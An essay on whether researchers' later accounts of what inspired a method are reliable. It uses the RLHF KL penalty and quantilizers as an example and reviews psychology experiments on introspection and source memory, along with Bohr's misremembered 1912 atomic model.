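# How reliable are researchers' own accounts of what inspired a method?

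## What it means to say that an idea inspired a method

Scientists and engineers often explain where a method came from by naming an earlier idea, such as a theory, a paper, a conversation or the outlook of some community. They do this in the introductions of papers, and again years later in interviews, talks and essays, when the method has become widely used. Historians use these statements as evidence of how discovery happens. Funders and students may use them to judge theories, since a theory that led to a useful method seems to deserve more support. How reliable the statements are depends on what researchers notice and remember, what they stand to gain, and what exactly they are claiming.

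The examples in the later sections come from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers in this field sometimes say that agent theory led them to a practical method. Agent theory here means general theory, formal or informal, of how goal-directed systems choose, learn or form values. A reader who did not see the method being developed wants to know whether the theory did lead to it.

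The reader may have two kinds of evidence about a method's origin. A retrospective account is what an author says about the origin once people know that the method works or matters. A contemporaneous record is dated material from the time of the work, such as a notebook, draft, message, recorded talk or code commit. A published paper falls between the two, because researchers write it close to the time of the work but already know how the experiments turned out.

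### Six claims in one phrase

An author who writes that a theory "inspired" a method may be making any of the following claims. Evidence that settles one of them often does not settle the others.

- The author had met the theory. A citation, an acknowledgement or a reading list can establish this, provided that it dates from before the method.
- The theory suggested the method, in the sense that the author was thinking about the one when the other occurred to them. The best evidence is a dated draft or message in which the step happens. Failing that, a telling sign is some odd detail of the method that makes sense only in the theory's terms.
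- The theory gave the author a reason to work on the problem. A person can learn from a theory that a certain failure is dangerous and then find the remedy somewhere else entirely. Grant proposals and early statements of purpose bear on this.
- The theory justified the method to other people. The published argument is itself the evidence. It shows nothing about timing, because authors can find a justification while writing up.
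- The theory explained the method afterwards. A proof or an analysis is enough here, and the claim can be true even if the inventors had never heard of the theory.
- The method would not exist without the theory. This is a claim of counterfactual dependence: without the earlier idea nobody would have made the method, or not then, or not that person. To judge it, a reader has to know which other routes to the method were open, and whether anyone took them.

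From here on, "influence" means that an earlier idea helped cause a method to be developed, whether or not the author noticed. An idea that suggested or motivated the method had influence, but one that only justified or explained it may not have. Influence is weaker than counterfactual dependence. If two colleagues would each have proposed the same trick in the same week, the one who spoke first influenced the method, even though it would have been developed without her.

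### A technical example: the KL penalty

One small component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how one of these claims can be true when another is false. RLHF trains a model on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

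The component in question is a penalty for straying from the starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They did not maximise the reward alone. They maximised

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

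Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability it assigns to $y$ given $x$. The starting model, $\pi_0$, stays fixed. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over outputs drawn from $\pi$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)\big)$ over the same draws. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. Most practical RLHF still uses this form, according to *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), but not every recent training run does. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* includes curves from a run with $\beta$ set to zero, where the reward came from automatic checks.

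The model that maximises $J$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the starting model's probability for each output, multiply it by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, and divide by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on fitting a model's answers to individual users, has a short derivation. For a fixed prompt, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y|x)$, and set the result to zero:

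$$r(x,y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0.$$

The logarithm therefore equals $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output, and exponentiating gives the formula.

For example, if the starting model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1, then the optimum gives them probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. C, which has the highest reward, becomes much more likely, but A and B remain possible. With no penalty, C's probability would be 1.

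Even this formula has a citation that is slightly misleading about its origin. *EXACT* credits the result to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, but Ziegler and colleagues had published the same expression, up to the normalising constant, in 2019. They used it to estimate how far their trained models fell short of the best possible. A citation often points to a convenient place to look something up, which may not be where it first appeared.

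### What the penalty's authors said

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied outputs. It also keeps the model's outputs close to those of the starting model, which the reward model learned from, because the reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. One of the appendix's samples from training without the penalty contains the words "These These These sound flowed instantly".

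These are justifications, and they may well have been motives too. The paper says the penalty follows earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

A reader can check that attribution. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make it obey rules of music theory, with a penalty on KL divergence from the original network. They did the same for strings of symbols that describe molecules. Their objective is the one above divided by a constant. They named their own source as KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy (a rule for choosing actions). They cited work on KL control going back to 2007 and said that two particular algorithms from that work inspired them.

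Jaques and colleagues also said that their motives differed from those of the inventors of the two algorithms. In $\Psi$-learning, the prior policy is the agent's own policy from the previous round of training, so the penalty makes each update cautious. In G-learning, the prior is uniform over actions, and the penalty corrects a tendency to overestimate how good actions are. Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what a network had learned from data, partly because "the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted". So the mathematics passed from one group to the next, but the reason for using it changed. The claim that KL control inspired the RLHF penalty is well supported if it means that KL control suggested the penalty's form, by way of the melody work, but much weaker if it is meant to explain why Ziegler and colleagues wanted a penalty.

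The documents show that *Sequence Tutor* influenced the penalty, but not that the penalty depended on it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) lists other research from before 2019 that used KL regularisation to keep policy training stable, including the 2017 paper on proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm with which Ziegler and colleagues trained their models. Without *Sequence Tutor*, they might have taken a KL penalty from that paper, used some other measure of distance, or used nothing until the gibberish appeared.

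### An explanation that came later

Three years after the GPT-2 experiments, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, remarked that the motivation for the penalty was not widely understood, and offered one. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, multiplies it by the weight of new evidence, and rescales the product into a posterior. The formula for $\pi^*$ has this shape. The starting model $\pi_0$ is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ plays the part of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Substituting it back into the objective gives, for each prompt,

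$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Bayesian view explains where the penalty term comes from. That is fair as mathematics, because anyone who sets out to approximate the posterior will find the penalty in the resulting objective. A historical claim that the penalty arose this way would need different evidence, which they did not offer. They credited the earlier use of the objective to Jaques, as Ziegler and colleagues had. They also conceded that the Bayesian view did not yet account for some regularities in RLHF experiments and gave little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

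Bayesian thinking may still have influenced the design of the penalty. Jaques and colleagues already called the original network a "prior policy" in 2016, and Korbak and colleagues placed their own interpretation in a tradition that treats control as a form of inference. But the 2022 paper is not evidence of that influence, since the equivalence holds whatever anyone had in mind in 2019.

### Quantilizers, and what a likeness can show

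Someone could easily claim that the same penalty came from agent theory. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of advanced AI, announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there. Taylor worried that an agent that maximises expected utility will find unintended solutions whenever its utility function leaves out something people care about. Her example was an agent built to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that ignores whether it causes a crash.

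Her alternative was the quantilizer, which uses a base distribution over actions, such as those a person would take, and a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions by utility, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability, and draws from those in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q=0.1$, it picks at random from the best tenth of what the person might have done. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the agent's average harm is at most $1/q$ times the average harm from drawing actions from the base distribution itself.

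Quantilization resembles RLHF with a KL penalty. Both methods start from a trusted distribution and shift probability towards outputs with higher scores, and both have a parameter that sets the balance between pure imitation ($q=1$, or a very large $\beta$) and pure maximisation ($q$ or $\beta$ close to zero). Both also address the concern that the score is wrong for some outputs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes quantilization as closely related to KL regularisation, which doesn't imply that one came from the other.

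The likeness is also limited because the RLHF penalty lacks the cap on each action's probability that is central to the quantilizer's safety argument. In the example with outputs A, B and C, suppose the reward model mistakenly scores C at 10 instead of 2. Under the KL penalty with $\beta=1$, C's probability rises from 0.34 to more than 0.99. A quantilizer with $q=0.4$ gives C a probability of 0.25 in both cases, because it uses only the ranking and never multiplies a base probability by more than 2.5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes the related point that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning errors that are occasionally enormous.

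Whether a method contains an idea therefore depends on how broadly the idea is described. In 2023, a commenter on the LessWrong forum argued, under *explained simply quantilizers*, that the important part of Taylor's work was a theorem about when quantilizing is optimal, rather than staying close to a safe policy, since RLHF does that too. RLHF does contain the broad idea of staying near something safe, but so does KL control, which is eight years older than the quantilizer paper. Nothing in RLHF's penalty corresponds to the theorem.

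There is better evidence that the penalty's authors knew about quantilizers, and for at least some of them it is close to certain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an agenda for practical safety research, cites Taylor's paper, and its acknowledgements thank both Taylor and Geoffrey Irving for helpful discussions. Two of its authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, later wrote the 2019 paper with Ziegler, Irving and four others.

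Contact between researchers is also weak evidence of inspiration, because it is common in a field this small. The citation is one of five in a single sentence about MIRI's work, which the agenda describes as more philosophical than its own. Elsewhere, the agenda suggests that demonstrations could provide a baseline policy and that designers could limit how far an agent explores away from it. This is already much of the idea behind the penalty, but it appears in a discussion of learning from experts that doesn't mention quantilizers. Similarly, Ziegler and colleagues thanked Ethan Perez for comments in 2019. He is the same Perez cited for the Bayesian reading, but nobody would infer from this that the GPT-2 team had that reading in mind.

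Ziegler and colleagues neither mention quantilizers nor cite Taylor. A brief search found no later remarks by any of them connecting their method to quantilizers, though it could easily have missed a talk or a forum comment. The only remaining evidence is the similarity between the two ideas, which people working on the same problem could have produced independently. The likelihood ratio for that similarity (how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false) cannot be far above one. The competing explanation is a named source that matches the method equation for equation.

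Even so, the attribution to Jaques does not quite rule out Taylor as an influence. Someone who had absorbed the quantilizer argument in 2016 might have found a KL penalty more attractive in 2019 than they otherwise would, and might have cited only the paper whose formula they used. The argument would then have influenced their motive, perhaps without their knowing it.

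## Whether people notice and remember where an idea came from

Psychologists can test whether people notice what influenced them by giving them a hint, observing whether it helps, and then asking what helped. The experimenter knows what the hint was and can check the answer, which nobody can do with a real discovery.

Researchers can fail to report what influenced an idea because they never noticed the influence, or because they noticed it and later forgot. A forgotten source may still appear in their own notes, but they could not have written down an influence they never noticed, so only someone else's record could reveal it.

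### Maier's two cords

In the classic experiment on unnoticed influence, published in 1931 as *Reasoning in Humans*, Maier gave 61 students at the University of Chicago a problem. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a large room, and the task was to tie their ends together, but they were too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. Poles, clamps, pliers, extension cords and furniture stood around the room. Most people soon thought of holding one cord in place with a chair, lengthening a cord, or pulling one in with a pole. Each time, Maier asked them to do it a different way. He was waiting for a fourth solution, which was to tie a weight to the cord in the middle of the room, set it swinging, and catch it as it came near while holding the other cord.

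Twenty-four of the students found the pendulum solution without help. When the others had worked for about ten minutes and run out of ideas, Maier walked to the window and set the middle cord swaying slightly as he passed. If a student still hadn't found the solution a few minutes later, he handed over a pair of pliers and said that there was another solution that needed no other object. If that failed too, he moved the cord again. Another 23 students found the solution after these hints, 19 of them after the first swaying alone. They took an average of 42 seconds from the last hint. The remaining 14 never found it.

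Maier then asked them where the idea had come from. Only 7 of the 23 mentioned the swaying cord, even when he asked specific questions. Eleven said Maier had been near the cord and had perhaps moved it, but they had paid no attention. If it had helped them, they said, they were unaware of it. Four said they had not seen it sway. One said she had thought of swinging the cord from the beginning.

Maier checked whether these people had simply needed more time by looking at 55 others who had no time limit. Of those who found the pendulum, 80 per cent did so within ten minutes. At that rate, with 24 unaided solvers in the main experiment, Maier should have had about six late ones, but he had 23. A few of the students who gave the hint no credit may therefore have been right. Still, 21 of the 23 late solutions came within a minute of a hint, which is hard to explain if the hints did nothing. The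 students also didn't seem reluctant to admit they had been helped, since three of the four who received the pliers mentioned them.

What best predicted whether someone credited the cord was how the solution had arrived.

| How the solution came | Credited the swaying cord | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 15 |
| In steps | 6 | 1 |

Those who solved the problem in steps first wanted to make the cord swing harder and only later thought of adding a weight, so they had spent some time thinking about the swaying. Maier thought that for the others, the whole solution appeared so suddenly that it kept them from being aware of what had prompted it.

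He also tried a different hint, twirling a weight on the end of a cord. On what he called limited data, it worked far less well than the swaying, even when he told people it might help. He then gave a small group both hints, with the twirling several minutes before the swaying. Three people solved the problem, all after the cord swayed, but all three said the twirling had helped and none mentioned the swaying. Maier concluded that they had credited the wrong hint. He was probably right, but three people are very few, and the twirled weight may have supplied half of the idea, which the swaying then completed.

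### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made Maier's experiment part of a broader argument. They proposed that when people explain why they did something, they report whichever cause they can think of that seems most plausible, rather than consulting a memory of the mental process. They judge plausibility using theories they share with other people, so when the real cause happens to be plausible, their report is right only in the way an outsider's guess would be. In Maier's experiment, a weight on a string seemed a more plausible reason for thinking of a pendulum than a cord that someone had brushed against.

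They reported stronger results from Maier's experiment than he did. They wrote that he had established that the twirling was useless, and that everyone who saw both hints credited the twirling and denied that the swaying had played any part. They didn't say that there were three such people, and Maier had written only that none of them mentioned the swaying. They also quoted a psychology professor who reported images of monkeys swinging from trees, and treated this as an explanation invented for an idea that came from the hint. But Maier's paper lists the professor among the people who solved the problem without a hint, so the images may have contributed to the solution.

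In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean–moon" was expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide". Over eight such tests, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of people who gave the expected word, from 10 to 20 per cent. Almost nobody mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, although nearly everyone could still recite them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports bore little relation to the actual effects. For one word, nobody reported an influence, and for another, more than twice as many people reported one as the pair could have affected.

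In a shop, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They attributed their choices to the qualities of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

These experiments show that people can overlook a cause in plain view, but they are weaker evidence that any one person's explanation was wrong. If a word pair raises the rate from 10 to 20 per cent, half of the people who answered "Tide" after learning it would have given that answer anyway, so a student who said he thought of Tide because of his mother's laundry may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people may often have been right to name something else as the more important cause. They also admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their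 own predictions about what would have an effect had been no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

### The outsider's guess

If people explain their own judgements using shared theories, an outsider with the same theories should explain them equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The files differed in whether they said the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, said how such facts would affect their own judgement.

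For intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses reached 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

The standard is good, but the experiment they based it on is weak. Each correlation comes from only five points, one for each factor, so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.31 runs from about −0.94 to 0.79, which rules out very little. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller reanalysed the same experiment and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They also objected that several of the original studies had used unsuitable statistical tests, that Nisbett and Wilson had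 never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that no observation could refute the claim as stated. They thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people have access.

Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to bring to mind, and when few other plausible causes compete with it. They also distinguished mental processes from private facts that a person knows and an observer doesn't, such as what the person was paying attention to or intended to do. A researcher may therefore know that she was reading a certain paper the week she had an idea. But when she says the paper gave her the idea, she may only be inferring this from the dates, as an informed outsider would.

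Readers can also compare a researcher's retrospective account with what an outsider would guess. If anyone familiar with the field would have guessed that a particular theory led to the method, the inventor's saying so adds little evidence. An account that names an unexpected source is stronger evidence, because shared assumptions about where such methods come from would not have produced it.

### Introspection or memory?

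Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more favourable account of verbal reports in 1980. In their view, people who think aloud during a task are stating the contents of working memory, the small amount of information the mind is using at that moment, and these statements are generally sound. Reports made afterwards are less reliable because they depend on what the person can still retrieve. Answers to questions about why something happened are less reliable still, because the reason may never have been in working memory, and people then infer one.

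This suggests another reading of Maier's results. He asked for explanations only after students had solved the problem. A student might have seen the cord move, thought briefly about swinging it, then become absorbed in finding a weight and forgotten the first step by the time Maier asked. The table fits this reading as well as Maier's own, since students who spent longer on the swaying would remember it better. Telling the two explanations apart would require a record of what the students were thinking in the seconds after the hint. Maier did ask students for their thoughts when they stood idle, but he reported no record of those seconds.

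On either reading, a person's failure to mention an influence is weak evidence that there was none. As a rough calculation, suppose that the swaying helped all 23 students, and that nobody would have mentioned it unless it had helped. Sixteen of the 23, or about 70 per cent, didn't mention it. The likelihood ratio for not mentioning it is then about 0.7, which would lower a 50 per cent probability that the swaying had helped to only about 41 per cent. This figure applies only to Maier's experiment, but it gives some reason not to make much of the fact that Ziegler and colleagues never mentioned quantilizers.

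### Unnoticed transfer between scientific problems

Schunn and Dunbar (1996) used tasks somewhat more like research than tying cords together. They gave 80 students at McGill University two simulated laboratory problems, a day apart. The first was to find out why viruses sometimes lie dormant in a cell. For two groups of 20, the answer was that an enzyme inhibited the virus. One of these groups discovered this through simulated experiments, and the experimenters told the other group the answer. For the remaining two groups, the enzyme either activated the virus or had no effect on it.

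The next day, everyone tried to work out how three genes in the bacterium *E. coli* control production of a substance that breaks down lactose. The answer was again inhibition, this time by two of the genes, while the third did nothing. The experimenters presented the problems as unrelated and gave them different screens and controls. They also began with a worked example that steered everyone towards the wrong answer, that the genes switch production on.

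Of the students who had encountered inhibition the day before, 41 per cent solved the genetics problem, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The first group also suggested inhibition sooner. All the students thought aloud as they worked, and the 80 transcripts contain only two references to the virus problem. Both came from students who had not encountered inhibition, and neither was about how the virus worked. One student remarked that the new problem was tougher than yesterday's.

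Schunn and Dunbar attributed the difference to priming, in which recent use of a concept makes it come to mind more easily. The evidence for the effect is not strong. Their comparison of solution rates gives a chi-squared value of 3.6 (two-sided p of about 0.058), which is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test. The students were also more aware than the paper's conclusion implies. In a questionnaire afterwards, 57 per cent of those who had discovered inhibition for themselves said they had thought about the previous day's experiment at some point. The experimenters didn't ask this group whether the problems were similar, but they did ask the group that had been told the answer, and two of its members named the common mechanism.

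Still, forgetting is a less likely explanation here than in Maier's experiment, because the transcripts record students thinking aloud as they worked. If they had consciously borrowed the answer from the virus problem, at least some of them should have said so at the time.

An experience can help a group solve a problem without making the difference for every member who solves it. Sixteen of the 39 students who had met inhibition solved the second problem. Judging by the other students' success rate, about eight of them would have solved it anyway. So the first problem made the difference for roughly half of the 16, but neither they nor the experimenters could tell which half.

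Schunn and Dunbar suggested that people are especially likely to miss the source of an idea when it is a general one they already have, such as inhibition. A new concept that they have met in only one place should remind them of that place. Schunn and Dunbar had not tested this, but if they are right, researchers should be better at naming the source of an unusual formula than the source of a broad outlook, which is often what they mean when they say a theory inspired a method.

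They also drew a strong conclusion about science, that many reports of where hypotheses came from are probably wrong. Besides their own experiment, they cited studies of scientists at work, including Dunbar's. Dunbar recorded the meetings of molecular biology laboratories and found that the scientists used many analogies while reasoning together but often could not recall them when he asked later. Such recordings partly serve the purpose of Maier's planted hint, because they establish what people had heard before the idea appeared, but they cannot capture an influence that nobody spoke aloud. Dunbar's finding also concerns forgetting an analogy, which is different from naming the wrong source.

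### When people do know their reasons

More recent work suggests that introspection is more accurate than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between two options, such as rental homes, that differed in nine attributes like size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then asked participants how much weight they had given each attribute, and estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. Unlike most earlier work, their analysis allowed for people who simplify, for instance by looking at a single attribute.

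For the rented homes, the average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the participants in the housing studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without those participants were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

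Morris and colleagues also applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. New participants saw all of another person's choices and were paid for accurately working out how that person had made them. They were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, even though those people had not been paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people's knowledge of their own reasons did not come only from shared theories or from inferences they drew by watching themselves choose.

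This would have surprised many specialists. The researchers described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80. Senior faculty made the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32.

The result is compatible with Maier's because the two experiments tested different things. The participants in 2025 knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. The attributes were on the screen, the participants weighed them a hundred times, and the final questions listed them. Nobody had planted a hidden influence. It is reasonable to trust people somewhat more when they describe considerations they deliberately weighed than when they say what made them first think of an option. A researcher can probably say why she chose one of two known penalties, at least soon afterwards, but she may be less able to say why she thought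 of a penalty in the first place.

Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the measures the researchers tried reliably predicted a person's accuracy, including questionnaires about how well people think they understand themselves. An author's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe their account.

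### Sources that people noticed and lost

Participants in all of these experiments answered questions within minutes or hours. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to get worse and more stereotyped with longer delays, as people forget the real cause and supply another that suits their own theories.

People can also lose track of what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children to integrate schools by race. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing met in groups of three, joined by a fourth student to whom the experimenters had given arguments for the other side. After the discussion, most of those who had favoured busing opposed it, and those who had opposed it were much less opposed.

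Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned them that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. The others remembered holding roughly the views they had just adopted. Those who had originally been in favour recalled, on average, having been against. No student said the discussion had changed their mind, though some said it had supported what they already believed.

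They had all listened to the arguments and noticed them, but they forgot that the position had come from someone else. A researcher who gradually accepts a colleague's way of seeing a problem could similarly remember having always seen it that way, and leave the colleague out of an honest account.

In cryptomnesia, the corresponding error about single ideas, a person hears someone else's idea, forgets it, and later mistakes it for a new idea of their own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied this in 1989 by having people in groups of four take turns naming items in categories such as sports or musical instruments. The participants then tried to recall their own items, and finally to name items that nobody in the group had mentioned. Depending on the stage, about 3 to 9 per cent of responses were items that another member of the group had contributed, although participants had been told not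 to give these.

That rate is low, and naming a sport takes little invention. Someone asked for a sport that hasn't been named yet may say "tennis" because it is an obvious answer, without any buried memory of hearing it. The errors people made when recalling their own contributions are more relevant to retrospective accounts. The session had only just ended, and they still claimed some of their neighbours' answers as their own.

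Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect studied a task that is closer to research. People in groups thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, then either pictured some of the ideas, including other people's, or thought of ways to improve them. A week later, they tried to recall which ideas had been theirs and to come up with new ones. Picturing another person's idea made little difference. Improving it made people considerably more likely to claim it as their own, but not more likely to offer it as a new idea. A later study found that improving an idea repeatedly made people even more likely to claim it as their own.

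A likely explanation is that people often infer a memory's source from its content, since few memories include a record of where they came from. When people have worked on an idea, they remember the effort and the details they added, which resemble what they would remember if they had thought of it themselves. In the experiment, memory became unreliable after a person had added only a sentence or two, but researchers who take up a suggestion from a meeting may spend a year improving it.

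### Shares of joint work

Most methods have several inventors, and an account of a method's origin usually implies who contributed what. Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly showed in 1979 that people tend to overstate their own part. They asked husbands and wives in 37 couples to estimate separately how they divided responsibility for each of 20 household activities. If both spouses had been accurate, the shares they claimed for themselves would have added up to 100%, but the average total was higher for 16 of the 20 activities.

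Ross and Sicoly attributed this to people recalling their own contributions more easily. Their participants gave more examples of what they had done than of what their spouses had done, and those with a larger difference tended to claim more responsibility. Vanity does not fully explain the pattern, because people also claimed too much responsibility for unwelcome things such as starting arguments. In research, each member of a team sees all of their own reading, false starts and calculations, but only part of everyone else's. Two colleagues can therefore give honest but incompatible accounts of a joint idea.

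Scientific journals have tried to settle such questions by asking authors to state their contributions on a form. In 2007, Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues tested whether authors who submitted manuscripts to a medical journal would fill in such a form the same way twice. The form listed contributions to choose from, such as conceiving the study, analysing the data or drafting the article. About two thirds of the corresponding authors gave at least one different answer about their own part the second time. Co-authors' answers about their own contributions differed about as often from what the corresponding author had declared for them.

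One changed answer on a list is a small discrepancy, and some of the categories are vague or overlap, so an author could reasonably be unsure whether a few comments on a design count as helping to conceive it. But these people were answering a fixed set of questions about a recent project they had worked on. A researcher interviewed ten years later about which theory lay behind a method has to answer a less well-defined question from an older memory. Giving the same answer each time would not show that it is true either, since a person can repeat the same mistake.

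### From students to researchers

These percentages should not be applied to researchers. The experimenters picked situations in which errors would be common enough to count, and most of their subjects were students who had no stake in the answer and no reason to keep track of sources. Researchers have a reason to keep track, because their profession expects them to cite what they used. They also take notes and argue with colleagues who remember things differently. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people report their reasons more accurately when their group has clear rules about what should influence a decision, and citation is roughly that kind of rule. Some sources are also very noticeable, such as a paper that someone looked up to copy an equation.

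Other differences make the task harder for researchers. An idea that takes shape over months has many possible sources, and most of them will seem plausible in hindsight to someone who knows the field. The researcher has usually improved the idea many times, and in Stark and Perfect's experiments, improving an idea led people to claim someone else's idea as their own. By the time anyone asks, the researcher has also learned how the method turned out and what others say about it.

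The reliability of an account probably depends a good deal on which part of the idea's origin it describes. Researchers should be fairly good at remembering that they used a particular formula or algorithm, and at explaining choices they debated at the time. They are likely to be worse at identifying what first suggested the idea or who said it first. They have the least evidence for claiming that they would never have had the idea without a certain theory, because nobody can remember what would have happened otherwise.

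## Scientists' recollections compared with their notebooks and letters

Historians can check the account a scientist gives decades after a discovery only if a notebook, letter or draft survives from the time of the work. Comparing the two seldom shows what caused an idea, but it often shows what the scientist had read and was trying to do, and in what order.

### Bohr's forgotten model

In 1961, two American learned societies set out to interview the people who had created quantum theory. Thomas Kuhn, a historian with a doctorate in physics, led the project, and he and John Heilbron concentrated on the interviews. By 1964, the team had held more than 200 interviews with 100 people, as Potters recounts in *Why would you expect me to remember that?* (2026). They had little time. Albert Einstein and Wolfgang Pauli had died in the 1950s, Erwin Schrödinger died just before the work began, and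 Niels Bohr died in November 1962, between two of his interview sessions.

Kuhn and his sponsors wanted to learn how the ideas had developed, but the answers disappointed him. In 1963 he reported that almost nobody could tell him much about "the sources of new ideas and problems". Thirty years later he remembered people asking why he would expect them to know such things. Their question was reasonable, since most of them were in their seventies or eighties and the work was more than forty years old.

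Bohr gave a firmer answer, and it was wrong. Kuhn and Heilbron had noticed hints, in his letters and in his famous paper of 1913, that he had developed a detailed quantum model of the atom some time before he connected it with spectra, the particular colours of light that each element gives off. They asked him about those months repeatedly. Bohr called the questions silly. He insisted that he could have done no significant work on models without the Balmer formula, which gives the wavelengths $\lambda$ of hydrogen's visible light as

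$$\frac{1}{\lambda}=R\left(\frac{1}{2^2}-\frac{1}{n^2}\right),\qquad n=3,4,5,\dots$$

where $R$ is a constant.

Documents that came to light later proved that he had done such work. In the summer of 1912, towards the end of a stay at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester, Bohr wrote Rutherford a memorandum about atoms in which electrons circle a small, heavy nucleus. Ordinary mechanics allows such an orbit to have any size. For one electron of mass $m$ and charge $e$, moving at speed $v$ and distance $r$ around a nucleus of equal and opposite charge, it requires only that

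$$\frac{mv^2}{r}=\frac{e^2}{r^2}.$$

Bohr added a rule of his own, that the electron's kinetic energy $T$ is a fixed multiple of $\nu$, the number of times it goes round per second:

$$T=K\nu.$$

Since $T=mv^2/2$ and $\nu=v/2\pi r$, the two conditions allow only one orbit, with a radius of $K^2/(\pi^2me^2)$. Bohr used the rule to explain why atoms are stable and have definite sizes, and extended it to atoms with several electrons and to molecules. He did not use spectra in this work, and as late as 31 January 1913 he told Rutherford in a letter that he was not dealing with the frequencies of visible light.

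In February a colleague in Copenhagen asked Bohr how his theory accounted for spectra, and in early March Bohr sent Rutherford the paper that made him famous. The rule had become $T=nh\nu/2$, where $h$ is Planck's constant and $n$ is any whole number. The earlier rule is the case $n=1$, with $K=h/2$. Higher values of $n$ give larger orbits, and an atom emits the light described by Balmer's formula when its electron drops to the second orbit from one further out. Heilbron later likened the colleagues who drew Bohr's attention to spectra to experimenters, since their intervention made him rearrange ideas he already had.

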